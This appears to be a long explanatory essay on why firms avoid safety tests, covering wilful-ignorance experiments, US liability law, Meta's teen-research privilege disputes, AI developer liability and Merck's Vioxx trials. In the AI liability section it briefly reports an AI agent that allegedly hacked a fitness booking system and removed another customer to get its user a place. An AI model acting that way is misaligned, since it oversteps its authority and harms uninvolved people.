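This kind of ignorance is common, but how common depends on the setting. *Reluctant altruism*, by Vu and Molho, reports an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, in which hiding the information reduced altruistic choices by 20 percentage points on average. Across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. They also cite studies in Norway that found no effect. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can greatly change the results.

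Nobody has shown that people who decline to click for information in a laboratory game would also avoid a crash test. Vu and Molho say that researchers still need to check whether choices in these experiments match behaviour outside them. A manager's decision can affect other people far more than a player's click affects one anonymous stranger, and the manager also has colleagues who may object and professional standards to meet. These differences could make avoidance rarer in firms. But in most firms an optional test does not happen unless someone asks for it, and that default produces the most ignorance in the laboratory.

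There is little direct evidence about managers. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) mention managers who avoid information about possible misconduct in their own companies, but only as background to another laboratory experiment. The argument for expecting more avoidance in firms is based largely on what managers stand to gain or lose.

### Who pays for the test inside the firm

A manager who orders a test has to answer for its cost, any delay, and a bad result. The benefit is that a stranger avoids an accident, perhaps years later, when somebody else may be running the department.

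Suppose the manager of the delivery van will receive a $20,000 bonus if the van launches on time. The angled crash test has a 20% chance of revealing a weak anchor, and the redesign would cost the manager the bonus. Asking for the test therefore costs the manager $4,000 on average. If the van goes untested, the manager is blamed only if the anchor is weak, the defect comes to light, and the manager is still there. If the chances of these are 20%, 30% and 40%, the manager has a 2.4% chance of being blamed. Being blamed would have to cost the manager about $167,000 before it was worth asking for the test.

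Testing can be in a company's interest but not in the interest of some people it employs. Making the company pay for all the harm gave the firm in the last section a strong reason to test, but it may not persuade this manager. Even if every defect came to light, the blame would have to cost the manager $50,000 to make testing worthwhile. The example assumes that the manager has no conscience and gets no credit for finding the defect. A real company could change the calculation by rewarding the discovery or moving the launch date without penalty.

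People can choose more selfishly when they share a decision. In another version of their game, Dana and colleagues gave two dictators power over the payment of a third person. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that the third person did badly only if both dictators chose selfishly, and that each was much more likely to do so than when deciding alone. People in a firm may be in the same position. If the engineer's manager, the head of safety and the head of production could each order the crash test, it is skipped only if all three decline, and each can think the others share responsibility.

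In another version, a computer picked one of the two outcomes at random if the dictator took too long. Regner (2016) notes that several dictators let this happen although they seemed to have had enough time, and that more of the others chose selfishly. A manager can do something similar by leaving the engineer's request unanswered until the launch date has passed.

### The value of not having been told

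Ignorance also lets senior people say truthfully that they did not know. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014), a third person watched the dictator game and could punish the dictator afterwards. When the outcome was unfair, the third person punished dictators less if they had not looked than if they had looked and then brought about the same outcome.

*Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* also reports that, when the outcome was not unfair, dictators who had stayed ignorant were punished more than those who had looked. An executive is less likely to be punished in this way. The third person in the experiment saw every decision, whereas outsiders seldom hear that a company declined a test if its product turned out to be safe. The executive can therefore receive a lighter punishment if there is a disaster and usually avoid punishment if there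 isn't. A written request from an engineer weakens this protection because it leaves a record that someone asked for the test.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can help institutions obtain resources, deny liability after a crisis, and present themselves as experts when outcomes are unpredictable. She draws on the American licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and disputes the idea that knowledge is always a source of power and ignorance a barrier to it.

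New Humanist magazine's introduction to an interview with McGoey gives the example of Rupert Murdoch, who said when Britain's phone-hacking scandal broke in 2011 that he had known nothing about the crimes in his media empire. Such a plea shows that ignorance is useful to people at the top, but not that they arranged to be ignorant, since the head of a large company really does not know most of what happens in it.

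People in an organisation can avoid looking for problems without anyone planning it. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) studies workplaces where people tend to ignore signs of trouble, and distinguishes them from cases such as the tobacco companies, where leaders set a single strategy. Managers who react badly to bad news may hear less of it, even if they never ask staff to keep quiet.

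### Fear of the result or confidence in the product?

Managers may also refuse a test because they sincerely believe that the product would pass. The record then lacks a test result, just as it would if they had feared a failure. Take the firm in the last section that always pays the full 300 for harm, can repair a defect for 60, and can test for 2. It should test if the chance of a defect is higher than 1 in 120. If the true chance is 1 in 5 but its managers believe it is 1 in 200, they will skip the test and cost the firm 46 on average.

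Overconfidence and fear of a bad result predict different behaviour. Managers who expect to pass have no reason to refuse a free test or to care who reads the report, while those who fear failing care a great deal and should become more cautious when the result is more likely to reach a court. A lawyer whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed largely gave up written reports after the Capital One ruling. Overconfidence can't explain that change, because the ruling gave nobody a reason to think better of the client's security. Fear also better explains why the tobacco lawyers steered scientists away from certain research.

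But these cases became known through documents and interviews with people who handle legal risk. Managers who refuse a test only because they are too sure of the product leave no incriminating memo, so overconfidence may be more common among undocumented refusals than among famous ones.

Self-interest can also produce the confidence. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could accept or reject it. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between those two options. Proposers stood to gain from the coin toss, and 81% of them thought it was fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair, while receivers guessed 46%. These were beliefs about fairness rather than safety, but a manager with a bonus at stake may be biased in a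 similar way when judging whether an untested seat anchor is safe. Spiekermann adds that a biased belief is much easier to keep when all of one's peers share it.

A manager who has come to believe in the product this way is being honest when they say the test was unnecessary. The threat of a larger penalty may not change their decision, because they do not expect the harm.

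## Does the law punish knowledge more than ignorance?

The firm in the worked example faced a knowledge penalty if it found a defect and didn't fix it. American courts sometimes impose such a penalty, mainly through punitive damages, which a jury adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. When nobody has studied a harm, a firm may pay nothing, because the victim can't prove what caused it.

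### The victim's burden of proof

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner bases an argument on this second point. She explains that a person who sues over a toxic product must show that it more likely than not caused the injury. For a cancer that appears decades after exposure, proving this takes scientific research, which the maker is best placed to do. A maker that does none can generally avoid liability, since neither the victims nor the government is likely to do it. A maker that does the research may give the victims' lawyers the evidence they lacked.

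Suppose 1,000 workers handle a solvent, and 10 of them would have developed a certain cancer anyway. If the solvent causes another 15 cases, 25 workers fall ill, and the chance that the solvent caused any one of their cancers is 60%. All 25 could meet the standard of proof, but only with a study that compares them with people who never handled the solvent. If each claim is worth $1 million, a maker that pays $3 million for the study exposes itself to claims of $25 million.

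Shavell concludes that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information. Wagner objects that this assumes victims can get proof from a source other than the firm. If they can't, a firm that doesn't test has a close to zero chance of having to pay for the harm it causes, far below the 47% at which testing became worthwhile in the worked example.

She objects only to ignorance that research could remedy. Some questions are beyond any practical experiment. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, scientists would need six million rodents. A first screening for serious hazards, by contrast, takes one or two laboratory tests. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, estimated how many substances lacked even this first screening.

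| Type of substance | Number in use | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% |
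| Other chemicals, output unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

The last three rows cover 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals, of which about 80% had no toxicity information. The figures predate 2016, when Congress made it easier for the Environmental Protection Agency to order tests. Companies tested more where the law required it, as it did for new drugs and pesticides. Chemicals made in large volumes were no better studied than the rest.

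They do not show that fear of lawsuits caused the gap. Wagner herself gives other reasons. A cancer study of one chemical cost $2–4 million by the mid-1990s, customers rarely preferred a tested product, and competitors could use a reassuring result for free. In a study of nine companies that she cites, design work was so divided that officials could wrongly assume somebody else had done the safety tests. Any of these would have left most chemicals untested even without toxic injury lawsuits.

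Wagner also limits the argument to delayed harms with many possible causes. If an injury appears at once, or if the disease is so rare that doctors can trace it to one substance, the victim can usually prove the cause without the maker's help. For example, a passenger hurt when a van's seat anchor tears loose can use the anchor as evidence.

### How a test report becomes evidence

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. An organisation must hand over an internal test report, along with the emails about it, unless a privilege applies.

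Evidence that a maker knew of a defect matters more to a claim for punitive damages than to one for compensation. Taylor explained in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis* (1993) that, under strict liability for a defective design, a victim seeking compensation need not prove that the maker knew of the defect, because courts treat the maker as if it did. Many courts required proof of actual knowledge for punitive damages, which 46 states then allowed. In a 1976 case that Taylor cites, a surgeon burned his eye on a badly insulated optical instrument. The maker had received reports of other faults but none of this kind, and the court counted the lack of similar reports against the claim for punitive damages. Lawyers therefore search a maker's files for proof that it knew of the defect, and Taylor argued that firms might avoid safety research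 so as not to create such proof.

The best-known case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in 1981.

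The appeal court relied heavily on Ford's own crash tests, in which impacts at 21 miles per hour had punctured the fuel tanks of prototypes and of a production car. Ford sold the car without a package of changes that, according to the court's opinion, would have cost $15.30 a car and protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

After the Pinto was already on sale, Ford prepared a memo for the federal safety regulator estimating the cost to society of rollover fires across all American cars and light trucks. It used the regulator's own figure of $200,000 for the value of a life. The popular account instead describes the memo as Ford's decision that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than an $11 repair. The cost document in the court's opinion was a separate 1971 report, which recommended delaying fuel-tank protection in Ford's cars until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

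Ford ran the test, saw the tank fail and went ahead with the car, and the punitive damages more than doubled what it owed Grimshaw. If Ford had never crashed a Pinto from behind, Grimshaw could still have sued for compensation, because the cause of the fire was plain, but he would have had much less evidence for punishment. If Ford had fixed the tank after the tests, he might never have been burned. Taylor quotes the same court defending punitive damages on the ground that they gave private individuals a motive to enforce the law.

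### When ignorance is no defence

Courts have several ways to hold a company responsible for what it did not find out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, against makers of asbestos products. The court held each maker to the knowledge of an expert in its field, whatever its staff knew. It added that makers had a duty to test their products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". The evidence suggested that none had tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

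An organisation held to an expert's knowledge takes a risk if it ignores published research, such as the decades of medical writing on asbestos disease. The standard has less effect when no research exists, because even an expert would not know that the solvent in the earlier example caused cancer if nobody had studied it.

Courts may also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this could count as knowing about the patent. It required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

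Many cautious managers would not meet those conditions. If the manager of the delivery van thinks there is a 20% chance that the seat anchor is weak, that is probably not a belief in a high probability. It is also unclear whether turning down a proposed test is the kind of deliberate action the Court meant. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, and state courts decide for themselves what proves knowledge in a claim for punitive damages. The doctrine works best against a company that already has strong suspicions and avoids confirming them, and it is harder to apply to one that stops looking before it has much reason to suspect anything.

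The most direct remedy would be to let victims sue over a failure to test as a claim in its own right. Many American courts have refused to allow this. Bexis, who writes for a blog on the defence side of drug and medical-device lawsuits, lists more than 50 such rulings, the earliest from 1972. The list includes only rulings that rejected the claim, so it doesn't show how courts divide overall.

The most widely cited reasoning on the list comes from *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device. The court reasoned that the point of testing is to find dangers that the maker can then remove or warn about, so if the product was safe or the warnings were adequate, the missing test injured nobody. Many of the rulings accept that makers should test, and treat this as part of the duty to design safely and to warn. The highest court of Massachusetts, for example, held in a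 breast-implant case that poor testing was relevant evidence for claims about design and warnings. In *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that a drug company had not tested properly for side effects. A Pennsylvania state court declined to follow that decision in 2010.

Whether failure to test is a separate claim matters little when the cause of a harm is obvious. The van's injured passenger, for example, can sue over the anchor. But it can decide the case when the harm is delayed. In *Jones v. Ortho* (1985), about an oral contraceptive, the plaintiff argued that the maker should have run further clinical studies. The California court refused to presume that those studies would have shown that the drug caused her illness, so to win on that argument she would have had to prove what they would have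 found.

### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal research at Facebook, now Meta, into how its Instagram app affected teenagers. State attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). They accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding this from the public. The District of Columbia filed its own suit, which led to a dispute over what Meta's lawyers had told its researchers.

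Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read four documents containing messages between researchers and summarised them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when related lawsuits were already under way. In two documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

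Attorney–client privilege normally keeps such messages out of court. Williams ordered Meta to hand them over under the crime–fraud exception, which removes the privilege from advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to think the exception applied, but said she was not deciding whether Meta had committed such misconduct. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said no findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

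Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes the federal court's reasons. Advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it beyond recovery, could lose its protection. But Meta had apparently not made the proposed changes to the plan for a study called MYST, and it still had the earlier versions of a slide deck that did include the lawyers' edits. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions of the deck so that its opponents could see what had changed.

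The other ruling, by a state court in Los Angeles, bears more directly on test avoidance. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes it. Under the ruling, legal advice about the direction of a client's future research is privileged, provided that nobody destroys evidence of the research or conceals it in litigation. The other side may tell the jury what the company chose not to study, but may not see the legal advice behind that choice. A lawyer can therefore advise a client in confidence not to begin a study, but risks losing the privilege by telling the client to destroy one.

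The two business groups argue that almost any advice about legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove. If that were enough to remove the privilege, they say, companies could not safely ask a lawyer to check a draft for careless wording. This is a reasonable objection to the breadth of Williams's order, but the privilege also protects some of the best evidence of why a company left a question unstudied. In July 2026 the District's highest court let the order stand because any error in it was not "clear and indisputable", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard for Meta to meet, so the decision does not amount to an endorsement of the order.

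The states' trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and ended in a settlement about a week later. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to limit children's daily use and strengthen parental controls. The maximum payment is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Because there was no verdict, nobody can say how much of the payment was for the alleged harm and how much was for knowing about it.

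The settlement does not cover the individuals and school districts that are also suing. A federal appeals court ruled in August that it could not yet hear an appeal by Meta and other companies in that litigation, as the digital-rights group EPIC (2026) reports, so the companies must keep producing internal documents. More recently, a judge ordered Meta to review again its privilege claims for 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with the abbreviation that lawyers use for privileged documents.

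### Making ignorance more expensive

One way to change the incentive is to make the company produce the missing research. The legal scholar Alexandra Lahav has proposed a "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order a company that neglected to study its product to pay for the study, even though the plaintiff can't yet prove the product did any harm. Wagner (2022) builds on this idea in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that disclosure is not enough and that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

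In the solvent example, such an order would cost the maker $3 million for the study and then up to $25 million once the results came out, which would remove much of the benefit of not knowing. The maker would still gain from the delay, because the order comes only after somebody has suspected the solvent and sued, and the research may take years. The court would also have to control the study's design, since a company that expects bad results has an incentive to propose a study that is unlikely to find them.

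A harsher reform would shift the burden of proof, so that a company that skipped basic tests would have to show that its product did not cause the injury. The plaintiff in *Jones v. Ortho* asked for something close to this. A solvent maker that skipped the tests would then face all 25 claims instead of none, and would pay for the 10 cancers that the solvent did not cause as well as the 15 that it did. Even the maker of a harmless but untested solvent could lose to the 10 workers who would have fallen ill anyway.

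A maker could protect itself by running the study. Suppose the study shows that the solvent causes 5 extra cancers instead of 15. If fifteen workers fall ill, the chance that the solvent caused any one case is one in three, and the maker can defeat every claim. The reform would therefore reward testing when the risk is modest, though the five workers harmed by the solvent would get nothing. The reform would be unfair if it covered questions that no experiment can answer. Wagner distinguishes basic screening from a full set of studies, so one possible limit is to shift the burden only when a company has not done the screening.

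Shifting the burden is the more likely of the two reforms to change what a company does before it sells anything, because the penalty for ignorance is larger and easier to foresee. Neither reform removes the knowledge penalty for a company that tests and then ignores the result. Taylor would have reduced that penalty by keeping test records away from plaintiffs who seek punitive damages, but this would also have hidden the evidence that counted most against Ford.

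### Liability for AI developers

American courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI, but more are coming. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm that people blame on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Victims would then have to prove that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model.

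Some of these harms will be easy to trace. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the software. Other harms will be harder to trace, as with the solvent. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The developer's own evaluations might be the best evidence that the model could help with such a theft, and a developer that never ran them would have no results to hand over.

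A European Union directive that applies from December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software, including AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. This relieves victims of part of the burden Wagner describes. But the presumption depends on how complex the case is, so a developer can face it even if it tested thoroughly.

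Under American negligence law, a developer's best protection is to do what other careful developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals could misuse it may be liable for the result. Public warnings from AI companies and researchers also make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the misuse, so a developer that stays silent about a well-known danger is taking a legal risk.

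The incentive to run a test is weaker when no competitor runs it. Skipping it breaks no industry standard, and running it may produce a report that a plaintiff can use if the developer launches with the problem only partly fixed. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so their habits largely determine which tests a court will expect.

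## How have drug companies avoided trials that could show harm?

Regulators will not approve a new drug without trials, but the drug company usually chooses the comparator, dose, patients and length of each trial. It can therefore design a trial to avoid an unwelcome finding, or not start another one once the drug is on sale. Court records make Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, one of the best-documented cases.

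### What the early Vioxx trials could detect

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocked only COX-2.

This had a possible drawback, because clotting depends on a balance between thromboxane, which makes platelets clump, and prostacyclin, which keeps them apart. In *John McDarby v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (2008), a New Jersey appeal over a user's heart attack, Judge Payne describes an early study in which Vioxx sharply reduced signs of prostacyclin but not of thromboxane. The study's chief investigator, Garret FitzGerald, suggested that such drugs could cause heart attacks and strokes. Merck's project team had noted the effect on prostacyclin by April 1998, a year before the drug went on sale.

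The trials that Merck submitted for approval could not settle whether Vioxx harmed the heart. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told a Senate committee that they included 5,771 patients in 58 studies, most of them short. Only 371 patients had taken 12.5 milligrams a day for more than a year, and only 381 had taken 25 milligrams a day for that long. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but a result at least that unfavourable to the drug would occur about 23% of the time even if it had no effect. A medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that only a larger set of data could answer the question. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 with no warning about the heart.

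Merck had a good reason to concentrate on the stomach. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* points out that stomach damage was the main known drawback of painkillers like ibuprofen, and that it is hard to know in advance which other side effects to look for. Merck also began to collect and classify heart problems across its trials after its scientific advisers recommended this in 1998.

But Merck's staff had discussed the heart risk before then. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, the pharmacologist Harvey Berman (2021) quotes emails from February 1997 about whether to allow trial patients aspirin, which prevents clots. One Merck employee warned that more clots would occur without aspirin and "kill [the] drug". Another suggested excluding patients at high risk of heart disease, so that a difference between the Vioxx group and the comparison group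 "would not be evident".

The email is strong evidence of test avoidance because its writer listed hiding a difference as an advantage of the design. This is true even though excluding these patients could also be defended on medical grounds. People who need aspirin for their hearts should not stop taking it for a trial, and aspirin irritates the stomach, so allowing it would have obscured the comparison Merck most wanted to make.

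### The VIGOR trial

In January 1999 Merck began VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, for eight months on average. The trial had no placebo group because the patients needed pain relief. It excluded people who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble. Merck used twice the recommended dose of Vioxx at the FDA's request, which made the trial a harder test of the drug's safety.

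| Events per 100 patients per year | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and other serious stomach problems | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Heart attacks | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Psaty calculated that if 1,000 such patients took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, they would have 24 fewer stomach problems, about 8 of them severe, and 6 more heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, but most patients recover fully from the stomach problems.

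Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck chose the second explanation. To account for the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of them. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevented 25% to 30%, and observational studies suggested that naproxen prevented 20% at most. According to Berman, a Merck scientist looked for published evidence in March 2000 and found only one study, of a different painkiller.

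Merck did have some reassuring evidence. It was also testing Vioxx against a placebo in more than 2,000 people with Alzheimer's disease or at risk of it, and an early look at that trial after VIGOR showed no difference in heart problems. An FDA reviewer who examined the Alzheimer's studies in November 2001 was less reassured. She counted nine deaths from heart attacks, strokes and related causes on Vioxx and four on placebo.

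Merck's presentation of VIGOR also concealed some of the harm. The trial stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks during that month. Merck reported these to the FDA in October 2000, but the article published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* the next month left them out. The journal's editors later wrote that at least two of the authors had known about them for months. The article also described the result as a lower risk with naproxen, so readers had to invert the ratio to see that heart attacks were four times as common with Vioxx.

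### The heart trial that Merck did not run

Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, received the VIGOR results in March 2000 and wrote the same day that the heart problems were "clearly there". In April he proposed a trial with 10,000 patients on Vioxx and 10,000 on Tylenol, a painkiller that works differently, with safety as its main outcome. He told a colleague in capital letters that they would not know for sure what was going on until they ran it.

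Merck considered such a trial in 2000 and decided against it. Its internal reasoning, which *The New York Times* reported in November 2004 and Berman quotes, was that there was no "compelling marketing need" for the study and that its "implied message" was "not favorable". Merck was worried about how buyers would react to the trial itself, since a company that sets out to count heart attacks seems to expect some, whereas in the economic models a firm worries about their reaction to a bad result. A result showing no harm would have come years later, after the most important period in Merck's competition with Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type.

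Scolnick tried again in September 2001, when he listed the studies he considered essential. The only one for Vioxx was a trial of heart outcomes. By February 2002 Merck had drafted a letter of intent for VALOR, a trial that would have compared Vioxx with a placebo in people who had recently had acute heart trouble, but it never took place either.

In July 2001 Merck's planners estimated that listing a heart risk in the label's "warnings" section would halve sales in 2006, while milder wording could raise them by 25%. The FDA proposed a warning in October, and Merck resisted. The label that the FDA approved in April 2002 described VIGOR's results in the less prominent "precautions" section. It also stated that nobody had done a study designed to compare heart risks.

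The evidence finally came from APPROVe, a trial set up to test something else: whether 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day could prevent bowel polyps. It compared 1,287 people on the drug with 1,299 on placebo. Those on Vioxx had 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.48 for those on placebo, a ratio of 2.25 (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 4.08). Naproxen could not explain this result, because nobody in the trial was assigned to take it. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

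### Did Merck avoid the test?

Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told CNN (2004) that the company first had confirmation on 23 September 2004 that its drug carried a higher risk than placebo. Merck withdrew the drug a week later. This timeline is a fair answer to the charge that Merck ignored proof of harm, but not to the charge that it avoided looking for it. Gilmartin also testified, correctly, that Merck had not been required to run a heart-safety study.

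Merck commissioned a report from a lawyer, John Martin, who concluded that its scientists and managers sincerely believed the naproxen explanation. Some of the emails support him. In February 2001 Scolnick wrote that he had been "sick at the thought" of harming patients but was no longer worried. Green, in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics* (2006), accepts that the belief may have been genuine but argues that a drug company should be judged by whether it relied on good data and took every reasonable step to protect patients. Sincerity also does not explain why Merck turned the trial down, since a company confident of the result had every reason to want the trial unless it was worried about how running it would look.

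Green also mentions the ethical objection that a placebo trial would have exposed people to a suspected risk without benefiting them. That rules out some designs, but Scolnick's first proposal gave the comparison group Tylenol rather than a placebo, and Merck was already running placebo trials in people who did not need a painkiller. Cost is not a convincing explanation either, since Merck spent $160.8 million advertising Vioxx to American consumers in 2000 alone.

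The case therefore meets the definition of test avoidance, though the record favours the plaintiffs. Judge Payne set out the facts that a jury could have accepted in their favour, and acknowledged not dwelling on Merck's "spirited defense". Others also left the question open. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, reviewed the trials of Vioxx and similar drugs published after scientists raised the alarm in 2001. It found none, publicly or privately funded, that was designed to measure the risk of heart attack or stroke.

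### What patient records could have shown

Other people could have looked for the harm without Merck's help. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' records to examine how early Vioxx's cardiovascular risk was detectable. It identified 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure while the drug was on sale.

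They analysed the records in two ways. The first compared these patients with 10,745 similar Vioxx users who had not had such an event. Over the whole period, current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug, and the difference first became statistically significant after three years. The second checked whether each patient was more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. The risk by this method was 83% higher overall, and the result was significant after two years, in 2001.

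VIGOR had already raised concerns about Vioxx by 2001, so the records would not have given the first warning. But neither method compared Vioxx with naproxen, so a signal from them that year would have undermined Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart, three years before APPROVe did.

The two-year figure is probably optimistic. Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which harm to look for, while a regulator in 2001 would have been checking many drugs for many harms and getting false alarms. The early estimate was also very uncertain, with a risk ratio of 3.94 and a confidence interval from 1.88 to 8.25. The second method can also exaggerate the risk of a new drug whose use is growing, because it always compares a patient with an earlier period.

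Most of the 100 million American prescriptions for Vioxx were written after the first concerns about its effects on the heart, according to congressional staff cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*. Psaty thought the drug may have caused heart attacks or strokes in tens of thousands of patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million worldwide, but that figure applies the excess risk found in the APPROVe trial to all 80 million users, many of whom took Vioxx for much less time than the trial's participants.

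### How a trial's design can hide a harm

Harm is harder to detect in a trial of low-risk patients. In one study of ordinary patients, naproxen users had 1.16 heart attacks per 100 people per year, about eight times the rate in VIGOR. A drug that doubled the risk would cause 1.5 extra heart attacks a year among 1,000 people like those in VIGOR, but nearly 12 among 1,000 ordinary patients. The trials largely left out the people in most danger, those with a history of serious heart or circulatory disease, who made up 42% of Vioxx users in another study.

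Short trials have a similar effect because they end before many events have happened. They also miss any harm that takes longer to develop. In APPROVe, the two groups diverged only after 18 months, although a later analysis of pooled trials found that the risk began within the first few months.

A trial can make a drug look better than it is by comparing it with a treatment that is poorly chosen or wrongly given. Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999), in *Problems in the Design and Reporting of Trials of Antifungal Agents Encountered During Meta-analysis*, examined trials of fluconazole, a drug for fungal infections, against an older drug, amphotericin B. Most patients assigned to amphotericin B took it by mouth, although the body barely absorbs it that way. A trial can also mislead by giving too low a dose of the comparison drug, which makes it look ineffective, or too high a dose, which makes its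 side effects look worse.

Many trials measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or blood sugar, instead of the illness that doctors want to prevent. Using a surrogate makes a trial quicker and reduces the number of patients it needs. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still cause harm in another way, which the trial will probably miss.

A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Such trials make sense when the new drug has another advantage, such as being easier to take, but a wide margin makes them easy to pass. If the margin is 30%, a drug that is 10% worse can pass. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored and almost always favor the industry sponsor*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) studied 319 trials published in 2011 that compared one treatment directly with another. Companies had funded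 57 trials designed to show that a treatment was equivalent to its rival or no worse, and 55 of these gave the result the sponsor wanted.

In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. When the maker of the drug being tested paid for the trial, the odds of a result in its favour were about 20 times higher. The confidence interval runs from about 4 to 93, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

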